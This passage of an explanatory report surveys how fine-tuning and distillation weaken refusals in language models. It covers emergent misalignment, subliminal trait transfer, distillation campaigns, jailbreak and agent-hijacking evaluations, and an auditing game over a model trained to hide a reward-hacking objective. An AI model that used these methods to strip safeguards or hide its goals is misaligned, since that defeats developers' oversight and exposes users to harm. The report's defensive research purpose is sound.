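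Their explanation is that the model still recognises a harmful request but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Starting the answer with a fixed, refusal-like phrase halved harmful compliance without changing the parameters, which would be hard to explain if the model had forgotten what was harmful. *DataShield* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's perception of harm intact and makes it more compliant in general. That is plausible for a dataset in which every instruction gets a helpful answer.

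None of this contradicts the formula, which follows from calculus, but researchers disagree about whether conflict measured at the start of training predicts the damage from the whole run. Wang and colleagues' results give Guo and colleagues unexpected support on this point. Most of the older gradient-based scoring methods they tested failed to rank the groups correctly by risk. For Qwen3-8B and Alpaca, the group that one method rated riskiest led to 2.91 percent harmful compliance, while the group it rated safest led to 25.82 percent. Wang and colleagues' own score does much better, partly because it corrects for answer length. A developer that uses a simpler method to remove a few odd-looking examples should therefore not conclude that the rest are safe.

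### Models that people have actually shared

In all these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the models themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) instead measured models that other people had fine-tuned and posted publicly. They compared each one with the official chat version of its base model on 15 public benchmarks. Five of these covered harmful requests and similar misuse, and the safety score is the average percentage of these cases that the model handled safely.

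The descendants of Llama-3.2-1B lost 4.9 points of safety on average, but the eight models in that average include Meta's raw base model, which comes before the chat version and isn't a fine-tune of it. Without that model, the average loss is about 3.1 points, and a single fine-tune that lost 14.2 points accounts for most of it. Another fine-tune gained 6.2 points.

The four descendants of Qwen3-1.7B lost no safety on average, but they refused far more harmless requests, and their score on that measure fell by 20.1 points. Changes in safety also varied widely between models. A coding model lost 13.5 points, while a model trained to call software functions gained 18.5 but became much worse at answering harmless questions.

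This is much less severe than the collapses seen in the laboratory. It is the closest evidence available on what builders produce, and it suggests that the worst laboratory results are not typical. But it covers only a dozen very small models, which Han and Takahashi chose partly for their good documentation, and some of their makers set out to weaken the refusals. A model's stated purpose was also a poor guide to how its safety had changed, so a company that downloads one of these models would have to test it to find out.

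### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour other than refusals. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing code with security flaws, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from the loss of refusal. A model that has lost its refusals is dangerous mainly when someone asks for something harmful, whereas an emergently misaligned one may give a harmful answer to an ordinary question. A developer that tests only harmful requests could miss emergent misalignment.

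*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports one replication. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. They then tried to correct the model by adjusting its internal activity while it answered. Its honesty score rose above the original level, but its rate of misaligned answers fell only to 20.8 percent at best.

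Unlike maths problems, insecure code and risky financial advice are harmful data, but a company could still collect them by accident from old software projects or the transcripts of an aggressive sales team. A toxicity filter would probably not remove them because they contain no insults or threats.

How often this happens is much less certain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites replications across model families, sizes and training methods, and describes the effect as robust. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that when Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models, only two became misaligned consistently across repeated runs, both among the largest. Both accounts could be true if many models can become misaligned in this way but few do so reliably. The size of the two models is a concern because commercial products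 often use models larger than those researchers can afford to train many times.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to small details of the training data. A difference in answer length explained most of why a handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Other results that rely on a quick cure may have the same problem.

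Nobody has settled why the effects of narrow training spread so widely in some models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before the narrow training to predict how well it would score on them afterwards. Some of the weakness therefore seems to be present already in the model the builder receives. Similarly, in Hopkins and colleagues' image classifiers, the upstream fairness penalty limited what later fine-tuning could achieve.

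### Keeping safety while fine-tuning

The most obvious of several ways to limit the loss of safety is to mix harmful requests, paired with proper refusals, into the fine-tuning data. Training then lowers a weighted sum of the safety loss and the task loss. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama with harmless SQL data. After five passes through the data, the model complied with 28.5 percent of harmful requests under ordinary fine-tuning, 20.0 percent with mixing, and 10.8 percent with a more elaborate version called DeepAlign. After 20 passes, the rates were 45.0, 38.5 and 25.0 percent. Mixing slowed the damage but did not stop it, and the best weighting differed from task to task.

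Zhang and colleagues propose removing the conflict from each training step instead. In the example with two parameters, the task gradient was (3, 4) and the safety gradient (−2, 1). Subtracting the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient leaves (2.2, 4.4), whose inner product with the safety gradient is zero. The task loss then falls by 0.242 instead of 0.25, and to first order the safety loss doesn't change. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), does this for blocks of parameters in a real model whenever the two gradients conflict. After five passes of SPF on either maths or SQL, Llama answered none of the harmful requests, and its task scores were within 0.3 points of those from ordinary fine-tuning.

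They also compared methods on a harder test, where the maths data contained a small number of harmful examples. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after five passes.

| Method | When it acts | Harmful requests answered (%) | Maths accuracy (%) | GPU-hours | Safety examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 97.4 | 84.9 | 1.26 | 0 |
| Vaccine | Before | 27.4 | 80.5 | 2.85 | 1,000 |
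| SafeTune (mixing) | During | 29.4 | 82.7 | 1.66 | 1,000 |
| Lisa (alternating safety and task data) | During | 12.6 | 83.2 | 1.52 | 500 |
| SPF | During | 0.0 | 84.7 | 1.61 | 1 |
| Antidote | After | 15.3 | 81.0 | 1.30 | 5 |
| EnchTable | After | 5.4 | 84.0 | 2.17 | 1,000 |

The drawbacks are modest. SPF took 28 percent more computing time than ordinary fine-tuning, and even Vaccine, the slowest method here, reduced accuracy by only about four points. But SPF's designers ran this comparison, and they did not measure whether the protected models had started refusing harmless requests. With SPF, Mistral answered 1.8 percent of harmful requests after maths training, far below its original 23.6 percent. That drop could be a real improvement, or it could partly reflect the excessive caution that Han and Takahashi found in the Qwen models.

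The older methods did much worse in *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026), which tested them after 20 passes of training on harmful data alone. A Llama 3.1 model of the same size answered 69.0 percent of harmful requests with Lisa and 61.9 percent with Antidote. Zhang and colleagues reported 55.8 percent for Lisa after 20 passes on purely harmful data, so the two results are broadly consistent. Developers need to know the training data and length of training to interpret any claim about how much safety a method preserves.

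Goel and colleagues use regularisation, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

L = αL_task + βL_KL, with α = 1 − β

L_KL measures how much the new model's answers differ from those of the original, safe one. The weight β goes up when a separate monitor rates the current batch of examples as risky, and down when the batch looks harmless. On five models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, this adaptive penalty kept harmful compliance between about 2 and 9 percent, compared with about 97 percent without it. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a penalty at all, since a simpler constrained version without the monitor kept harmful compliance between 4 and 14 percent. Against a subtler set of examples, which trained the model to be obedient without containing harmful answers, the adaptive penalty only reduced Qwen2.5-7B's harmful compliance from 22.8 to 16.0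 percent.

Training a small adapter instead of all the parameters also gives some protection, though Guo and colleagues found that this protection fades as the amount of data grows. They found that a few safety examples can restore refusals after fine-tuning has weakened them, as one would expect if the model still detects harmful requests.

Han and Takahashi's repair needs no further training. They derive a small patch from the original chat model and add it to any fine-tuned model of the same family. Once the prompts are ready, making the patch takes a minute or two on one older graphics processor. It raised the Llama models' safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points they had lost. Averaged over safety, cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general ability, the patch recovered about 55 percent of the loss from fine-tuning on the Llama models and about 36 percent on the Qwen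 models. The trade-off between safety and answering harmless questions was clearer on the Qwen models.

### What the developer needs to know first

Each of these methods requires some knowledge or access. Regularisation requires the original safe model for comparison, and either a second model to judge the answers or a monitor trained on labelled safety data. Han and Takahashi's patch only works if the developer knows which base model its copy came from and can get the safe version, so a developer with no record of the copy's origin may be unable to use it. A customer of a provider's fine-tuning service can add safety examples to its data if the provider accepts them, but it can't change the training procedure, so only the provider can apply SPF or regularisation.

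Knowing the original safety data matters less than the gradient account might suggest, at least for plain refusals. SPF got its results with one generic example that an ordinary developer could write in a minute, a question about bypassing safety checks followed by a polite refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that the directions calculated from a single example overlapped by more than 80 percent with those from a full batch, and that the protection extended to fraud, malware and violations of privacy.

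It is much less clear that this works for safety behaviour other than refusal. Nearly all the methods were tested on whether a model answers harmful requests, but good behaviour often requires a more specific response than a refusal. For example, a generic refusal would have been a poor remedy for Mythos 5's weaker conversations about suicide and self-harm. A company fine-tuning a model for a counselling service would need examples of good replies to people in distress. It would also need to know that the original model had been trained to give such replies before it could check whether the fine-tuned model still did.

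## What distillation copies and what it leaves behind

A company that fine-tunes a model starts with the upstream developer's safety training, though it may lose some of it. Distillation starts with only the teacher model's answers, or sometimes the probabilities behind them, so the student model can learn the teacher's good behaviour only where those answers show it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, describes distillation as a way to transfer skills to smaller models "with minimal performance loss". Performance here means success at tasks, so a student can match its teacher at coding and still behave quite differently when someone asks for help with a crime.

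### What the student learns to match

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. A student model can learn from the token the teacher model picked or from the teacher's whole list of probabilities.

The simpler objective is to imitate the teacher's text. For a single position, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, write the loss as

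−Σᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the student's probability for token i, and yᵢ is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all the others. Only one term survives, the negative logarithm of the student's probability for the teacher's token. Summed over all positions and prompts, this is the same loss as in ordinary fine-tuning, except that the teacher wrote the examples.

The other objective is to match the teacher's probabilities, usually by minimising a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

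D(q‖p) = Σᵥ q(v) log (q(v) / p(v))

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's. The divergence is zero only when the two lists agree.

Suppose someone asks how burglars defeat a common lock. The teacher gives a probability of 0.7 to starting its answer with "Here", 0.2 to "Sure" and 0.1 to "Sorry", while the student gives 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. If the teacher's answer starts with "Here", the text loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51, and it would be the same if the teacher had given "Sorry" a probability of zero. The divergence is 0.108 − 0.134 + 0.230, or about 0.20, and the largest term comes from "Sorry". Training to reduce the divergence therefore moves the student's probability of "Sorry" toward the teacher's, even though the answer contains no refusal. Training on text would have the same effect if the builder collected many answers to this question, because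 about one in ten would begin with "Sorry", but most builders have little reason to ask the same question that often.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues could not use the second objective because OpenAI did not reveal the probabilities of their teacher, o1-mini. Unlicensed copiers of hosted models often have the same problem. A licensed builder may be able to negotiate for more access. If The Information's account of Apple's access to Gemini is right, Apple could have used either objective.

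Which model generates the text also matters. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from answers the teacher generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each position. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines on-policy distillation with the reversed divergence, D(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v)). In the lock example, the largest term would now come from "Sure", an opening to which the student gives a much higher probability than the teacher does. On-policy training can correct mistakes that the teacher would never make, so the teacher's answers would never show how to recover from them.

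### Why a coding dataset may contain no refusals

A company that wants a coding assistant might send 100,000 ordinary programming tasks to a hosted model and train a student on the answers. The teacher would refuse to write ransomware, but the tasks include no such request. If the teacher mistakenly refuses 20 harmless tasks, the company will probably delete those refusals because they are useless as examples of good code. No part of the training loss then depends on how the student responds to a harmful request.

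The student's response to such a request will depend mostly on which model it started from. A raw pretrained model has not been trained to refuse, and 100,000 helpful answers will not teach it to. An open-weight chat model begins with its own developer's safety training, but the coding answers may weaken it, just as harmless fine-tuning data did in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The company does not get the teacher's refusals in either case.

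External safeguards are even harder to copy through distillation. When a provider's classifier blocks a request, the customer gets only an error or a short notice, with no answer to train on. An answer that the classifier lets through doesn't show how it made its decision. A copier could record which requests the provider blocks and train its own filter on that record, but this would be a separate project, and the filter would be reliable only for the kinds of request the copier tried. The provider carries out account checks and monitoring itself, so a student model cannot learn to do them from answers about code.

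### Asking the teacher for refusals

The obvious remedy is to send the teacher harmful requests and train the student on its refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did this in a February 2026 study to improve refusals in languages other than English, where safety training is often weaker. They sent o1-mini about 28,000 prompts in ten languages from a public safety test, and trained adapters for three open-weight chat models on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages missing from the training data. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that produced an unsafe answer.

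| Model | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1 | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 |

All three students became less safe, although Llama's change was small enough to be chance. Repeated runs confirmed the decline in the other two, with averages of 19.7 percent for Gemma and 8.6 percent for Qwen. Larger students from the same three families also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. The training damaged more than refusals, since the original three also lost 4.6 to 7.8 points of accuracy on school maths problems.

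One likely cause is that many of o1-mini's replies were not plain refusals. Another model, acting as judge, classed 57.2 percent of them as simple refusals and 33.1 percent as "boundary" replies, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without giving dangerous information. A small student model may learn from these to engage with harmful requests, but not where to stop. When the researchers removed the boundary replies, the loss of safety shrank or even reversed, depending on the model. They think forgetting, in which narrow training erases earlier training, played a larger part, but the evidence for that is less direct.

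All the student models had already been through their own developers' safety training, so the study shows that a teacher's refusals can disrupt existing safety behavior. Training a raw model, which answers almost anything, on the same 28,000 replies might well make it safer, but the study didn't test this.

Shang and colleagues had more success in October 2026 using SafeLM-1.7B as the teacher, a small model whose designers built safety into pretraining. They rewrote moderately unsafe web pages in a safer form, and turned the worst ones into dialogues with refusals and into educational articles. SafeLM's safety survives later fine-tuning much better than ordinary safety training does, but the model itself is weak. Shang and colleagues tried to pass this durability on to a more capable student, SmolLM2-1.7B. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on four public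 tests, before and after one pass of fine-tuning on maths problems. It also gives average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

| Model and training | Before maths | After maths | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, after ordinary safety training | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| Student, on-policy from an ordinary safe teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |
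| Student, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| Student, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

The two students of SafeLM looked almost equally safe before the maths training, and only further training showed that one student's safety was more durable. A builder that tested either model on arrival would get nearly the same result. It could detect the difference by fine-tuning a copy and testing again, which takes little effort for a model of this size.

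The off-policy student is the closest of these to what an unlicensed copier can make, but it had access to the teacher's probabilities, so a student that only imitated text might do worse. The successful method needs those probabilities and the prompts from the teacher's safety pretraining, and an upstream developer could give both to a licensed partner. This is the clearest experimental reason to think a cooperative licence could make a distilled model safer, provided the licence includes both and the teacher has durable safety to pass on.

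The method has been less effective on students from another model family. After the maths training, Llama-3-8B answered 11.9 percent of harmful requests with distillation from SafeLM and 16.7 percent with ordinary safety training. The advantage for SmolLM2 also disappeared once a fifth or more of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained teacher to work with, which is far smaller than any commercial frontier model. Access to a teacher's probabilities also doesn't guarantee safety by itself. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite a study, then under review, in which matching those probabilities did about 50 percent more damage to safety than imitating the teacher's text.

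More surprisingly, Shang and colleagues used distillation to pass on a teacher's lack of knowledge. The teacher's developers had removed hazardous biology from its pretraining data. After distillation, a more knowledgeable student scored 31.3 percent on a test of hazardous biology, and later maths training raised this only to 32.0 percent. A conventional method of erasing knowledge initially lowered the score to 28.1 percent, but it rose to 36.3 percent after the same maths training. However, the distilled student had lower general ability, scoring 51.4 percent compared with 56.9.

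### How cyber skill transfers

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, argues that unauthorised distillation is a safety problem because the copy can gain a model's skills without its protections. The paper's experiment measures the transfer of cybersecurity skill but does not test whether refusals also transfer.

OpenAI had a teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, do programming and defensive security work. It then trained two student models from the same starting model, one on the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that customers can see and the other on the full reasoning, which OpenAI hides. OpenAI then gave both a little reinforcement learning. The table shows the students' scores, in percent, when they were allowed to reason the longest, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

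| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known software weaknesses. The teacher's tasks were all authorised and its security work was defensive, but the student that saw the teacher's full reasoning became better at attacks. A teacher that refuses every request for an attack can therefore still pass on much of the skill needed to carry one out.

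However, when the students had to reason briefly, the one trained on summaries scored 18.0 percent on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, while the other scored 13.6 percent. The news report gives no score for the starting model, so the figures compare the two kinds of data but don't show how much either student gained in total. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning limits how much capability a copier can take. That is a reasonable reading of the results when the students reasoned at full length, though OpenAI also has a commercial interest in hiding the reasoning.

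Developers who copy frontier models may be able to extract less of their reasoning in future. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra as first released in September, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If these protections hold up outside the company, they will reduce the skill that unlicensed student models gain from copying, but they won't teach those models to refuse harmful requests.

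### Traits that pass unseen

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's bad habits even if the builder reads through the training data and removes anything objectionable. They instructed a teacher to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too, although the data did not mention them. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud's group found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and that another group later found it in a small Gemma model.

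The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same starting model, or at least closely related ones. A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' mathematical argument shows why. Suppose both models begin with the same parameters, and the teacher has since changed by a small amount Δ_T, which made it fond of cats. For any input, even a list of numbers, the teacher's output shifts by roughly J Δ_T, where J is a table of slopes showing how each output changes with each parameter. A student that takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, with step size η and squared error as its loss, changes its own parameters by

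Δ_S ≈ η Jᵀ J Δ_T

and the inner product of the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η ‖J Δ_T‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction, or at least not against it, whatever the input is about. A student that starts from different parameters has a different table of slopes. The inner product can then have either sign, so training on the numbers does not consistently push the student towards cats.

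This argument gives the direction of one small training step, but not how much of a trait the student picks up over full training. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a weakened tendency to refuse harmful requests passes from teacher to student. They weakened the refusals of two teachers by adjusting their internal activity, then collected the teachers' answers to about 1,000 harmless prompts to train the students. Each student started from the same model as its teacher. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that succeeded against each model.

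| Strength of adjustment | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

They summarised the transfer as a ratio, the rise in the student's rate divided by the rise in the teacher's. For the most strongly adjusted Qwen teacher, this is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. The Llama students picked up almost none of the change until their teacher had nearly stopped refusing, and then they picked up between 25 and 32 percent of it. The Qwen students picked up about a third of the change even when their teacher was only moderately adjusted.

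These figures may overstate how much transferred without visible signs in the text. The prompts were harmless, but the adjusted teachers wrote ordinary prose, which can differ visibly in many more ways than a list of numbers. A teacher that has stopped refusing may drop warnings from its harmless answers or sound more eager, and a student could learn that from the text in the normal way. At the strongest setting, 19 percent of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled. König and colleagues say future work should repeat the test with random adjustments to confirm that weakened refusals are what transferred.

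König and colleagues trained only adapters. This may matter, because *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, the most widely used type of adapter. If that is right, subliminal learning is less of a concern for builders who retrain all of a model's parameters.

Subliminal learning requires both models to share a starting model, so it is unlikely when a company trains its own model on another company's answers. It is more relevant to a builder that distils a large open-weight model into a smaller related one, or distils from someone else's fine-tuned version of the model it is using. Such a builder needs to know where both models came from, which public documentation often leaves out.

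Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested a teacher and students with different starting models. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on matched controls. The researchers built the students by training an American model on the teacher's answers to financial questions, and the students were no more censored than the original model. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that sells models of this kind, so an independent repeat would be useful. But the result is what one would expect, because the financial training data didn't contain the teacher's political refusals, just as a coding dataset wouldn't contain its refusals to write ransomware. Distillation leaves out any behaviour, good or bad, that the prompts do not bring up.

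### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, tool use, and reasoning. Anthropic says it identified each laboratory with high confidence and describes the kinds of evidence it used, such as account metadata, but the post does not include the records.

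OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* made a similar accusation on September 30. It said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of a July campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI was less sure about the rest of the campaign and said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot. OpenAI told the outlet it was withholding further information for security reasons.

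The US government went further the same month. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It also claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o.

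The advisory lists the models from which DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had been public since January 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind, but the dates are wrong as they stand. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so using its outputs would not by itself be misconduct.

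DeepSeek had already denied part of this. In the exchange with reviewers that *Nature* published with the R1 paper in September 2025, the company said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its pretraining data, which came from the web, would have included some AI-generated text. This denial came before Anthropic's accusation and does not address the claims about Claude. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment on the OpenAI case, but its article contains no reply. Anthropic's post does not include a response from any of the three laboratories.

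The two companies making accusations compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic argues in its post for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and OpenAI supports stronger chip controls and a law that would let the government sanction foreign distillers. The agencies do not sell models, but they openly express concern about American technological leadership in their advisory. These interests do not make the accusations false. Several accusers name the same laboratories, which is some evidence that they are right, but weaker evidence if the agencies relied on information from the companies, as they probably did at least in part.

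Even if all the accusations are true, copying cannot account for everything in these models. Sixteen million exchanges, at a generous 10,000 tokens each, would come to 160 billion tokens, while developers pretrain large models on many trillions. The copied exchanges could shape post-training a great deal, but the laboratories still had to design and pretrain their own models. They probably understand much more about how their models work than a small company that trains a downloaded model on a few thousand answers.

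### How safe the accused laboratories' models are

Anthropic writes that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the original, but its post includes no test of this claim. The best independent evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models. CAISI is part of the same government that accuses these laboratories, but it publishes results that others can check on open-weight models.

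CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading American ones to agent hijacking, the prompt-injection attack described earlier, and to jailbreaking. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on American frontier models. With a common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

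The evidence on Moonshot's models is harder to interpret. CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking is mainly informative about ability. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities after its release. CAISI reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

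That finding doesn't show that K3 is more willing to help an attacker than the American models in the same comparison. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the evaluators had switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do. Customers normally use those models with the safeguards on, while K3's downloaded parameters come without a provider's filter. The practical risks therefore differ, but some of the difference comes from releasing the parameters and would exist even if Moonshot had never obtained an answer from Claude.

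K3 was also much weaker at the hardest attacks. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench but failed to run code of its own choosing in any of 41 tasks involving V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest comparison models succeeded in an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the gap. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work. If so, the teacher's external safeguards would have limited the student's skill without making it more cautious. OpenAI's experiment counts somewhat against this explanation, because defensive tasks were enough to improve a student's attacks. However, that student had seen the teacher's full reasoning. Moonshot may also have put less effort into cybersecurity than into general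 coding.

A hosting provider's filters can also affect comparisons of refusals. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited K3's refusals and honesty, warns that some of its figures reflect the hosting provider's behaviour as well as the model's. A tester who reaches an open-weight model through a hosting service may record a refusal that the downloaded model would not give.

None of these evaluations isolates the effect of distillation. Researchers would need to take two copies of the same starting model, train only one on the teacher's answers, and then give both the same safety training. CAISI compared finished products from companies with different priorities, budgets and legal pressures. DeepSeek's models could be weak at resisting hijacking because the copied answers contained no attacks, or because the company put little effort into training against attacks, and the test results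 would look the same in either case.

The better explanation for missing refusals seems to be that the copier did little safety work. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments, and a laboratory that can build a model of K3's size could easily write thousands. If Anthropic's account is right, DeepSeek used Claude to write acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored topics. It could also have used Claude to collect examples of how to handle requests for malware.

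This explanation is weaker for behaviour that is harder to notice than a refusal, such as a good reply to someone in distress. Someone copying the model would have to think to prompt for such replies in many different ways, and then recognise what was good about them.

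## What can be found out by testing from outside

A company that copies a model, or downloads one with a model card that gives little detail, can still test it without help from the upstream developer. Upstream developers depend on testing too. It works well for common faults but much less well for rare ones, because a rarer fault typically takes more tests to find.

### What a clean result proves

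Suppose a model fails with the same small probability p each time someone uses it. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and, if the tests are independent, passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean result became unlikely, meaning a chance of less than 5 percent. The borderline value solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

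Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but if it is 1 in 1,000, a product with a million uses a day would fail 1,000 times a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the company would need three million tests without a failure.

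Some faults appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. If 1 input in 100,000 contains it, the chance that it turns up at least once in 3,000 tests is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e^(−0.03) ≈ 0.03

The company therefore has about a 97 percent chance of missing the fault, and about ten users a day would then run into it. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time, so its rarity in ordinary use does not protect against deliberate misuse.

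The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and both conditions are hard to meet. A tester might write 100 prompts and reword each one 30 times. If the rewordings nearly always pass or fail together, the 3,000 tests give little more information than 100 would, and the bound is closer to 3 percent. Tests made of single questions may also miss faults that develop over a long conversation. Anthropic raised this problem in a November 2026 paper, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The tester also has to notice the failure, which is difficult when, for example, an invented legal citation looks real.

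*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict rare failures from a small test set. The tester estimates how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did. One query that has never produced it might still do so once in a hundred attempts, and another only once in a million. The tester then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the worst cases among far more queries, as engineers estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. The test queries still need to resemble real ones, and the paper suggests taking them from past use or a small beta test. If none of them comes near the trigger, the forecast will probably miss the fault too.

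### Searching for a hidden fault

A tester can also search for faults deliberately. The experiment closest to a downstream developer's situation is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. One group of researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, and four other teams tried to identify it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means doing what earns a high score in training even when it isn't what the developer wanted.

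*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts an auditing game in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The team that failed could only query the model and had neither its weights nor its training data. This is consistent with outside testing being a poor substitute for inside knowledge, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the query-only team. The game also can't show whether access to the weights or to the training data mattered more.

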